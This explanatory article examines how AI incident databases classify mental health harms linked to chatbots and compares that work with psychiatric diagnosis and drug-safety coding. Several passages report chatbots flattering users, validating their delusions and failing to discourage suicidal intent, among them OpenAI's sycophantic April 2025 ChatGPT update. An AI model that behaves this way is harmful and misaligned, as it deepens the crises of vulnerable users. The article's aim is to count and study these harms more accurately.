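# Classifying mental health harms from AI chatbots for incident reporting

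## How AI incident databases record psychological harm

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which someone alleges that an AI system led to harm. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which human editors compile, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles from news reports for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Their entries range from car crashes to fraud, and include cases of people who became delusional, harmed themselves or died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Regulators and researchers have reason to count these cases to learn whether a product is hurting people, but whether the counts can show this depends on how the entries are created.

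A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. The chatbots discussed here, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and the companion characters on Character.AI, run on large language models, which are statistical models trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The model builds a reply one fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely next fragment based on the conversation and the reply so far. The user's earlier messages therefore affect each reply, including when a long conversation has been about a strange belief. Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether a reply is true, although developers add further training and filters.

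That further training pushes the model toward replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. One result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT and began to withdraw the update within days. A New York Times article in the AI Incident Database quotes OpenAI as saying the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions or reinforcing negative emotions". The article also reports that users' troubling experiences began before that version and continued after it, so the April update cannot account for all of them.

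### Adverse events, incidents, exposure and signals

AI incident reporting has only begun to adopt the terms that drug safety uses for harms of uncertain cause. An adverse event is a harmful occurrence during or after exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. An AI incident also requires someone to claim that the use or failure of an AI system led to the harm. If a student who uses a chatbot every evening for homework is hospitalized with a first psychosis, that is an adverse event on timing alone. It becomes an incident once a parent, a doctor or a lawyer claims that the chatbot contributed. Drug regulators collect adverse events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will turn out to be caused by the drug. AI databases collect incidents, so they miss every harm that no one has blamed on a chatbot.

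Exposure is how many people used a system and how much they used it. Dividing a count of harms by exposure gives a rate. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of deaths alone would mix changes in safety with the growth of air travel. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If the risk per user had stayed constant, harms would have grown about sixfold over that period. Counts also rise when people become more willing to report harms, for instance because of press coverage.

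A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and justifies investigation. For example, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their mental health, or that of a relative, friend or partner. The accounts often described delusional beliefs, a chatbot that seemed to validate them, and intensive use. Four of the second-hand accounts concerned a suicide. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts, so the sample cannot show how common such harm is. The researchers call the result preliminary signal detection and make no claims about prevalence or causation.

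### How an entry comes about

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, and held 1,460 incidents. Most contributors submit news articles they come across in their ordinary reading, and an editor decides whether and how to record each one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a source document, from an incident, which is the editors' own short account of an event. One incident can have any number of reports. To qualify, a source must describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near harm, and a causal role for the system. Editors test for a causal role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The editor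 writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, using "allegedly" or "reportedly" where the source only alleges something, and records the date, developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems.

The OECD monitor works without editors at this stage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles, and compares the event with the ten most similar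 entries in the monitor to decide whether they belong together. New articles can join an event for four days. After that, the OECD says, they are likely to become a separate event. The monitor is the much larger of the two databases, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026.

The two definitions of an incident also differ on causation. The AI Incident Database requires only an alleged harm in which an AI system is "implicated", while the OECD requires that the system "directly or indirectly" led to the harm. The OECD's software therefore cannot classify an event as an incident without also classifying the AI system as a direct or indirect cause of the harm.

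Both databases reflect what the press tends to cover. Mengesha and colleagues note that a harm has to be noticed, attributed to AI, written down, disclosed, picked up by the database and found to be within scope, and that cases drop out at every step. The databases readily capture a sudden death in an English-speaking country that leads to a lawsuit, but they miss most cases in which someone gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot or gradually changes what they believe.

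The databases' labels do little to sort the incidents they admit. The OECD has one label for harm to the mind, "Psychological", and it does not cover every suicide. The OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) carries only "Physical (death)", so a search for psychological harm would miss it. The AI Incident Database uses classifications that outside groups contribute and, according to its *List of taxonomies*, remain responsible for. One of them, the MIT AI Risk Repository, divides AI risks into 23 subdomains. A language-model tool applied these labels, and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes that tool as a proof of concept.

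Chatbot cases tend to fall under subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use". The AI Incident Database defines this label to cover people who treat an AI system as human, trust it or rely on it, and become emotionally or materially dependent. It also covers criminals who exploit that trust and people who consult a chatbot in a medical emergency. Because the label describes how people use a system rather than their state of health, analysts cannot use it to distinguish a delusion from a suicide attempt.

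### Statistics and studies entered as incidents

*Incident 1253* in the AI Incident Database, dated 27 October 2025, has label 5.1. On that day OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mania or psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence in a given week. It estimated that about 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million of 850 million weekly users. The database records all of these users under one incident. It lists only groups as harmed parties, such as "ChatGPT users" and "Emotionally vulnerable individuals". The description also includes WIRED's reporting that some users had been hospitalised, divorced or died, but doesn't link these outcomes to particular people.

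Another problem with OpenAI's estimate is that it does not count harms. People in a suicidal crisis talk to whoever or whatever is available, and the 0.15% reflects how many of them talked to ChatGPT, whether it made them worse, helped them or did neither. Mengesha and colleagues use the same figure as a denominator to estimate exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which a chatbot could have done harm, while the database records it as an incident.

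A composite entry records many people, or a study or statistic, as a single incident. In the database's current guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor now exclude by default aggregate claims that cannot be traced to identifiable events, and they direct aggregate studies to a separate category of "issues". The rules normally apply to new and actively revised work, and older records will be addressed in planned clean-ups.

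Composite entries can also count the same person twice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 951* concerns a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI chatbots that pose as therapists. Its harmed parties are two teenagers who already have their own entries (826 and 863), so adding up the victims in all three entries gives the wrong total. Readers who see only the description of 951 may also misidentify the chatbot involved. According to the description, the boy who died had been talking to an "AI therapist", but according to the editor's note on the same page, the initial reporting concerned a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Incident 1106 is another composite entry, which gathers press accounts of several people under one number.

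The most common composite entries in the OECD database are based on research. The OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) turns studies from MIT and Stanford into an entry about users worldwide. A more serious case is the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, which concerns a study of Danish psychiatric patients' records. The software's explanation for classing it as an incident is that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Patient notes that record both chatbot use and worsening symptoms cannot alone establish that the first caused the second, since people who are getting worse may also turn to chatbots more. The summary also gives the size of the patient group, 54,000, but not the number of people harmed, so a hasty reader can easily mistake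 54,000 for the number harmed.

Two OECD entries on research from Brown University suggest that these judgements are unstable. *AI Chatbots Systematically Violate Mental Health Ethics, Study Finds*, from October 2025, describes chatbots that mishandle crises and reinforce harmful beliefs when people use them for counselling. The monitor classed it as an incident because the harms were "occurring and documented". *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Counseling Pose Ethical and Safety Risks*, from March 2026, describes the same failings and appears to cover the same study, but the monitor classed it as a hazard because "no actual harm or incident is reported". Hazard seems the right classification for a study of how chatbots behave, unless the study also followed what happened to their users. The monitor did not detect the repetition through either the four-day window or the comparison with earlier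 entries.

### One death, several entries

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. His case has its own entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1192* (2025), with eight reports attached. The number of reports can mislead, because two are the same BBC article at different web addresses and a third opens with the story of a young girl. A count of incidents would include Raine's case once.

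Raine's death first appears in the OECD monitor in *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), dated 27 August. Three days later, *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025) combines what seems to be the same death with that of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for the Connecticut case. In November, when OpenAI answered the lawsuit, the OECD monitor created another entry for Raine. Its software labelled most of the articles about OpenAI's denial as describing an incident and a few as background. The same cluster includes an article about advertising in the American holiday season.

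Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composites.

Published research can also count the same case more than once. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed news stories about specific people whose mental health had reportedly deteriorated in connection with a chatbot. The researchers searched Google News in English and French for articles from November 2022 onward and screened the first 100 results of each query. Of 214 articles, they kept 71, all published between September 2025 and January 2026. Two coders extracted the details from each article, and the team gave articles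 about the same person a shared identifier, which left 36 unique cases.

Suicide was the most common outcome, at 35 of the 61 "cases" in the abstract (57.4%), followed by psychiatric hospitalisation at 12. According to the methods section, the unit of analysis is the media report, and 61 is the number of articles for which the coders could record an outcome. The articles cover only 36 people, so the 35 on suicide cannot be about 35 different people, because that would leave one person to account for the other 26 articles, including the 12 on hospitalisation.

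Counts of articles can differ greatly from counts of people. If nine newspapers cover one person's death and one newspaper covers another person's hospitalization, nine in ten articles report a death, although only one of the two people died. Repeated coverage probably affects the review's most striking contrast, that the outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors and 17 of 35 about adults. Deaths that lead to lawsuits draw repeated coverage, and 42 of the 45 articles with a coded entry for legal action mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues warn that their percentages describe reporting, not risk, and that they have no total number of users to use as a denominator. But every article carries a case identifier, so they could have counted people, which would have been more useful.

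The review is more reliable as a description of the evidence the press uses. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, family testimony in eight, a lawsuit or complaint in seven, and police or medical documentation in one. Reporters mostly wrote "alleged" (33 articles) and wrote "caused" in five. But only four of all 71 articles raised any other explanation for what had happened, and in 38 the person's psychiatric history was unknown or unmentioned. Both databases draw mainly on this kind of journalism.

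### What a usable record has to answer

To be countable, a record would have to establish what happened, to whom, with which system, and how strongly the system is linked to the harm. Existing entries sometimes come close. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* (2026) concerns Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder who, according to his lawsuit, spent weeks in March 2025 discussing religious delusions with the model GPT-4o. His complaint alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that he was Jesus and did not redirect him when he expressed suicidal intent. He took an overdose on 28 March and survived. Naming the specific model matters because a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name, as Atherton and McGregor point out.

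Even so, the field for harmed parties also lists "Chatbot users" and "People with bipolar disorder", as if the event had happened to all of them. The entry has no risk label, so a search by label would not find it. Its information about the chatbot's part comes from the complaint of a man who is suing the company. That is no reason to disbelieve him, but the entry has no field for the quality of the evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that uncertainty about matters such as cause and the extent of harm is unavoidable. Editors can still record how uncertain each case is. At present, they use "allegedly" both for a case with months of chat logs and a medical file and for one that rests on a relative's guess.

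## What makes a psychiatric category reliable and valid

Editors must agree on what kind of harm a case describes before they can record how uncertain it is, and two people who read the same report may well disagree. Psychiatrists have faced this problem for more than a century. No blood test or brain scan can confirm most mental disorders, so psychiatrists base their categories on what patients say and do and how they fare over time. People who classify chatbot harms rely on the same kinds of evidence, usually secondhand.

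Psychiatrists judge a category by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is the degree to which people who independently assess the same case put it in the same category. A category is valid if it picks out a condition that is really distinct from other conditions and from ordinary life. Psychiatric classification has made more progress on reliability than on validity, but less on reliability than many psychiatrists assumed.

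### From Kraepelin to written criteria

In the 1890s the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin classified severe psychoses, illnesses that involve delusions or hallucinations, by their course as well as their symptoms. Patients with dementia praecox, now called schizophrenia, usually got worse over the years, while patients with manic-depressive insanity had episodes and recovered between them. Two people with the same delusion could therefore belong to different groups, and a doctor who saw each of them only once might not be able to tell which. Most news stories about chatbot harm similarly describe the person only at the moment of crisis.

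By the 1950s, few American psychiatrists shared Kraepelin's interest in diagnosis. Psychoanalysts ran almost every university department, and many thought a diagnosis could harm the patient. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history drawing on the memories of two participants, cites early studies in which pairs of psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis barely more often than they would by chance.

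Such disagreement can distort national statistics. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* describes differences in admission rates that puzzled researchers in the 1960s. Hospitals in the United States admitted new patients with schizophrenia at a rate about 50% higher than hospitals in England and Wales, while the English and Welsh rate for manic-depressive psychosis was nine times the American rate. Real differences of that size would have been an important clue to the causes of both illnesses.

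To test whether the gap was real, the US-UK Diagnostic Project had its own psychiatrists assess patients in both countries in the same way. Cooper and colleagues compared consecutive admissions to one American and one English hospital, and found that the project's diagnoses differed less between the countries than the hospitals' own did. *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders* (Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues, 1970) traced most of the difference between New York and London to the hospital staff. Among patients without addictions or organic brain disease, New York staff tended to diagnose patients of all kinds with schizophrenia, whereas London staff diagnosed some kinds mainly with schizophrenia and others mainly with mood disorders. Cooper and colleagues also found real clinical differences between the two groups of patients, so diagnostic habits did not explain the whole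 gap. A gap between two AI incident databases, or a jump in one database after its operators change the labelling software, needs the same check before anyone interprets it as a difference in harm.

Meanwhile, a group at Washington University in St. Louis was working out how to make diagnoses that others could repeat. In the mid-1950s Eli Robins and a colleague studied 134 consecutive suicides. They asked spouses, relatives, friends and family doctors a fixed set of questions, wrote down the answers word for word, and analysed the interviews independently of each other. When there was too little evidence for a diagnosis, Robins entered "undiagnosed". The two investigators concluded that 95% of the people had been mentally ill when they died. Their study is a close precedent for investigating deaths that follow chatbot use, because they could not question the person and relied on what others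 remembered. Unlike reporters, though, they asked every informant the same questions.

In 1972 the St. Louis group published criteria for 14 disorders, known as the Feighner criteria after John Feighner, the trainee who proposed the project. Each disorder had a list of symptoms and a rule for how many a patient needed, and some also had a minimum duration or a list of conditions to rule out. A definite diagnosis of depression required five of eight symptoms. The group had adapted this list from a 1957 study that required six of ten. When someone later asked that study's lead author how he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." Nobody had tested whether five of eight worked better than four or six.

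The group had better reasons for its choice of symptoms. It dropped constipation from the depression list because most constipated people are not depressed, although many depressed people are constipated. It left "lack of guilt" out of the criteria for antisocial personality because clinicians could not assess it reliably. The criteria for alcoholism originally covered how much and how often a person drank, but the researchers had trouble establishing the amounts. When they reviewed 96 people with the diagnosis, they found that omitting those items did not change it. The criteria they kept concern the damage that drinking had done to a person's life. Each item in a case definition for chatbot harm needs to be checked in the same way, for whether it distinguishes people who were harmed from those who were not and whether a coder could determine it.

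In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association adopted explicit criteria throughout the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM-III. The editors described most disorders without reference to supposed causes, so that psychiatrists who disagreed about causes could still agree on a diagnosis. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the editors put reliability first and expected validity to follow. In DSM-III, clinicians also used five separate axes to record mental disorders, personality and developmental disorders, physical illness, recent stress, and how well the person had been functioning. A clinician could record that a depressed man had just lost his job without deciding whether the loss had caused the depression. The association dropped the axes in DSM-5, the 2013 edition, but a record of chatbot harm would clearly benefit from separating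 an illness from its circumstances.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The usual measure of reliability is Cohen's kappa, which expresses how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two raters read the same 100 reports of chatbot harm, and each marks 10 as involving a delusion. Both mark 5 of the same reports, each marks 5 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 85.

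Their raw agreement is (5 + 85) / 100, or 90%. But two raters who each marked 10 reports at random would also agree most of the time. Both would mark the same report in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases, and both would leave it unmarked in 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, which makes an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is the improvement over chance that the raters achieved, divided by the largest improvement they could have achieved:

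κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

Much of the 90% agreement could arise by chance because most of the reports involve no delusion. If each rater had marked 50 reports, 45 of them the same, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Because kappa depends on how common a category is, a value from a psychiatric ward does not apply to a set of news stories.

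The example also shows that two raters can report the same total while disagreeing about which cases count. Each rater marked 10 reports as delusions, but they agreed on only 5 of the 15 reports that at least one of them marked. A regulator who received only the totals might think they confirmed each other.

### What trained clinicians achieve

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) measured how well clinicians agreed on the diagnoses planned for DSM-5. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with a variant called the intraclass kappa, which treats the two clinicians as interchangeable and would also give 0.44 in the example above. They obtained usable estimates for 23 diagnoses, some of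 which appear here with the researchers' judgement of each. All are for adults except the last, which comes from a children's clinic.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Verdict of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | Good |
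| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Non-suicidal self-injury | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.01 | Unacceptable |

The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain its poor result. Results also varied between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, so the pooled figure of 0.56 does not represent either site well.

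The result for self-injury matters most for chatbot reports. The proposed diagnosis was meant to separate young people who cut themselves without wanting to die from those at serious risk of suicide. At the one clinic with a precise estimate, agreement was slightly worse than chance. Agreement at a second clinic was 0.77, but there were so few patients that the confidence interval ran from 0.25 to 0.99. Coders of chatbot reports will have to make much the same distinction, usually without being able to ask the person what they intended.

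The verdicts in the table are open to dispute. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, objected to calling such values acceptable when other fields of medicine call them unreliable. It cites a study of children's skin lesions whose investigators rated their own reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading researchers of the 1970s considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory. It reports a kappa for schizophrenia of 0.57 in 1974, 0.81 in the DSM-III trials and 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials.

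Differences in method may explain some of that fall. Regier and colleagues note that in a third of the DSM-III cases both clinicians rated the same interview, which removes one source of disagreement, and that many diagnoses had fewer than six patients. Studies for the World Health Organization's ICD-11, the international counterpart of the DSM, reported a reliability of 0.87 for schizophrenia. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* attributes the gap between 0.87 and 0.46 to study design, but also cites a meta-analysis in which neither the type of interview nor the choice of manual explained why results differed. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how researchers obtained it.

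People who code news stories should find it easier to agree than these clinicians in one respect, because they all read the same text, whereas a patient may tell the second clinician something new. But coders cannot ask questions, and the text may leave out information they need, which may make agreement harder.

Boberg and colleagues tested the first of these conditions without the second. They sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases, all with enough information for a diagnosis, and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but allows for many raters, was 0.48. Experienced doctors agreed no more than beginners.

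Results varied widely between cases. For a textbook case of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors chose the intended diagnosis. For a case of schizophrenia with prominent obsessions, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors often focused on the most striking symptom and gave too little weight to the decisive one. They had not told the doctors to work through the official criteria, so the study measures ordinary judgement and doesn't show how much a strict checklist would have helped. Coders of chatbot harm can expect similar trouble with mixed cases, and probably more of it, because reporters don't write news stories to include all the information a diagnosis requires.

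A shared definition does not guarantee agreement either. *Spurious precision* reports a study that diagnosed 50 patients with a first psychosis by four procedures, all based on the same edition of the DSM. Any two procedures agreed in only 66% to 76% of cases. Coders therefore need both a shared definition and shared instructions on which documents to read and how to handle missing information.

### Why agreement does not make a category valid

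Regier and colleagues use fever to show that a category can be reliable without being valid. Two nurses with thermometers will agree almost perfectly on who has a fever, but those patients will have influenza, malaria and many other illnesses that need different treatments. Likewise, two coders could agree perfectly on which users had told a chatbot that it was conscious, but that group would mix people with delusions, people with a considered philosophical opinion and people writing a story. Validity still depends on reliability, because if clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, researchers cannot assemble a group of patients to study for a common cause or outcome.

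In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, Robins and Guze (1970) proposed five tests of whether a diagnosis is valid: clinical description, laboratory findings, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up over time, and family studies. They used follow-up and family studies to argue that "schizophrenia" with a good outcome was a different illness from schizophrenia with a poor one. Most diagnoses have since done badly on these tests. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* reports that no laboratory finding is specific to any psychiatric disorder, that many patients' diagnoses change over the years, and that a wide variety of disorders can appear in one family. Follow-up is the test that an incident database could most easily support, by letting reporters add to an entry months later.

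Robins and Guze assumed that disorders are separate and asked only where the borders lie. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, saw this as a flaw in their tests, because depression might shade into anxiety or ordinary unhappiness with no border at all. Kendell and Jablensky would call a category defined by symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" surrounds it, meaning that few people fall between it and its neighbours. Most attempts to find such zones had failed, although they add that researchers had seldom done the right kind of study. They also cite surveys in which fairly small changes to the definition of a disorder such as depression greatly changed the number of people who met it. Anyone who tracks chatbot harms over several years should therefore expect a revised definition to change the count even if nothing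 else has changed.

Kendell and Jablensky argue that a category without natural boundaries can still have utility if it provides real information about what is likely to happen to a person or which treatment may help. Utility depends on the purpose. For example, the concept of schizophrenia is invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Nobody has shown that any kind of chatbot harm is a distinct disease, and a reporting system does not need it to be one. The categories will be useful enough if they sort reports into groups that need different investigations or remedies.

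### Objections to fixed categories

Once a diagnosis has a name and an official definition, people tend to forget that it is only a useful category and treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms, an error philosophers call reification. For example, a doctor might say that a man hears voices because he has schizophrenia, although hearing voices is part of the definition of schizophrenia. The phrase "AI psychosis", which comes from press coverage, carries an additional risk because it seems to name both a disease and its cause. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* cites teachers who find that students overlook important features of their patients' experience when they take diagnoses too literally. Andreasen (2006), in *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America*, regards this loss of careful description as an unintended consequence of the DSM. An incident database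 can reduce this loss by keeping the original account next to the code, so that later readers can disagree with the coder.

Some comorbidity, meaning the presence of two or more disorders in one person, arises because the manual splits one condition into several. Regier and colleagues explain how this could lower kappa. Faced with a traumatized veteran who drinks, worries and feels hopeless, one clinician might record PTSD, alcohol use disorder, generalized anxiety and depression, while another might decide that PTSD covers everything. They would disagree on three diagnoses despite seeing the same symptoms. DSM-III avoided some of this by letting severe disorders override milder ones, but a large population survey showed that the rule discarded valuable clinical information, and later editions relaxed it. Chatbot cases raise the same difficulty, because a woman who talks to a chatbot all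 night, stops seeing her friends and comes to believe that it is sending her secret messages could count as one harm or several.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that labels also change the people who receive them. People, unlike minerals, can learn how experts classify them and may come to act and see themselves differently. Experts then revise the category to fit the changed behaviour, which is why Hacking called this a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality. After American therapists and television made the diagnosis familiar in the 1970s and 1980s, far more patients came forward, and they reported more personalities each. If people learn from news coverage what a chatbot delusion is supposed to look like, later reports may resemble one another partly for that reason. Their similarity would then be weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. If a record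 includes the date and the person's own words, analysts can at least compare accounts from before and after widespread publicity.

Some researchers would replace categories with dimensions, which describe how much of a trait or symptom a person has. According to Kendell and Jablensky, Kraepelin moved toward such a view late in life. The US National Institute of Mental Health set up its Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) to study functions such as the response to threat or reward across diagnostic boundaries, using both biological and behavioural measures. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium of researchers introduced in 2017, groups symptoms that tend to occur together into narrow dimensions, then groups those into a few broad ones, such as a tendency to anxiety and low mood. Both approaches avoid arbitrary borders. HiTOP also makes comorbidity expected rather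 than puzzling, because neighbouring symptoms share a broad dimension.

Neither approach suits a reporting system without changes. A regulator needs to know how many suicide attempts people reported last month, which requires a yes or a no for each report, and a grieving parent cannot score a child on a set of statistical dimensions. Doctors have long combined the two approaches for blood pressure, which has no natural gap between normal and high. They set a threshold because they have to decide whom to treat, but they also record the measurement. A report form can likewise include both the category and a measure of degree, such as how firmly a person held a belief or how far a suicide plan had gone. Analysts could later move a threshold without rereading every report.

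### Rules for categories of chatbot harm

Coders should describe a harm before they explain it. The man's family and the company's lawyers could both accept the description "He believed that the chatbot was a prophet, and stopped sleeping." The label "chatbot-induced psychosis" includes a conclusion about cause. Psychiatrists use some diagnoses that name a cause, such as substance-induced psychosis, but these require evidence beyond the symptoms.

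Each category also needs written exclusions. *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III* recounts that, under the Feighner criteria, a patient who had had a full episode of depression or mania could not be diagnosed with schizophrenia. For chatbot reports, a definition of delusion would have to exclude beliefs that a user voices only as part of a role-play. The exclusions should mark where a category ends. If they also ranked the harms, so that recording a delusion prevented recording a suicide attempt, the database would lose information, as DSM-III did.

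Coders should be free to give one person several codes. A man who becomes deluded and then tries to kill himself has suffered two harms that call for different responses. The codes will then outnumber the people, so the database has to count people separately. The instructions also have to state when overlapping symptoms justify a second code.

Finally, the designers should test agreement before anyone relies on the counts. Two coders who have not conferred would code the same set of real reports. The designers would then calculate kappa for each category, rewrite the definitions of categories with low agreement, and test again on fresh reports. Rare categories need extra cases, or the estimate will be as imprecise as the one from the second self-injury clinic. Regier and colleagues recruited fewer patients with common disorders and more with rare ones, then weighted the results to match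 the clinic's real mix. At one site, 47% of patients qualified for the PTSD group, but that group made up only 18% of the sample. The test should also offer coders Robins's option of "undiagnosed", because coders who have to choose a category for a report with too little information will count harms that the report doesn't establish.

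## How drug safety systems code an adverse event

Drug regulators have the same problem on a much larger scale. Doctors, patients and relatives send them accounts of suspected side effects, often vague ones, and coders turn each account into a record that analysts can count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected 15.4 million separate cases between 2015 and early 2026, according to *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*. Coders follow fixed rules about which accounts to accept, which terms to use and what to leave out. Most of these rules would also work for chatbot reports, but the rules for describing the product would need substantial changes.

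### What a report must contain

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has applied the current international rules since 18 March 2026. Under EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an individual case report needs an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspect product and, in most cases, at least one adverse event. If one of these is missing, the drug company must try to obtain it before submitting the report.

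"Identifiable" means only that a specific, real person exists. The patient's sex, initials or age group is enough, and a reporter can remain anonymous if the company knows the reporter is a real person. A social media username alone is not enough. Second-hand accounts count as incomplete. A statement that begins "Twenty patients experienced…" is not a case until the company can link the event to a particular patient.

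These rules would keep most composite entries out of a count of chatbot harms. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis would not qualify because it names a product but no identifiable patient. News stories and lawsuits about a specific person could still qualify, because EMA has companies handle both like any other report.

The reporter does not have to show, or even state, that the drug caused the event. Regulators assume that anyone who reports an event spontaneously suspects a link, and they leave causation to a separate assessment with its own scales. Companies also record misuse and overdoses that did no harm, but they normally submit these as case reports only where local rules require it. A chatbot database could follow this practice for transcripts in which a chatbot endorses a tester's made-up delusion, since these are useful evidence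 about the product but involve no harm to anyone.

### From the reporter's words to a dictionary term

Once a report qualifies, a coder translates it into terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States use as their standard. MedDRA has five levels. Oracle's *Code an adverse event term*, a software manual, gives the example of a patient who feels "queasy". The coder picks the lowest level term "Feeling queasy", which belongs to the preferred term "Nausea". "Nausea" falls under the high level term "Nausea and vomiting symptoms", then the high level group term "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", and finally the system organ class "Gastrointestinal disorders".

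The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the dictionary's fixed links determine the higher-level terms. Analysts usually count preferred terms, each of which represents one medical concept. The lowest level terms under a preferred term are mostly different ways to express the same concept, but some are more specific. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) gives the example of "Bilateral otitis externa", an infection of both outer ears, which belongs to the preferred term "Otitis externa". An analyst who counts preferred terms therefore cannot tell whether one or both ears were affected.

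Most of the 27 system organ classes cover a part of the body or a type of illness, such as psychiatric disorders, but the list on TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)* page also includes "Social circumstances" and "Product issues". A preferred term can belong to more than one class. For example, analysts can find influenza under either infections or respiratory disorders.

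The most important coding rule for chatbot reports is not to add information that the reporter didn't give. *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA* (Garmann, Samdal and colleagues, 2025) quotes MedDRA's guidance to "select terms for all reported information, do not add information". Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA, 2025), tells its coders not to assume a diagnosis from reported symptoms. If the reporter gives both a diagnosis and symptoms, and the coder is unsure whether they fit together, TGA prefers recording both. For a provisional diagnosis, the preferred option in MedDRA's guidance is also to record both, because doctors may later change the diagnosis while the symptoms remain the same.

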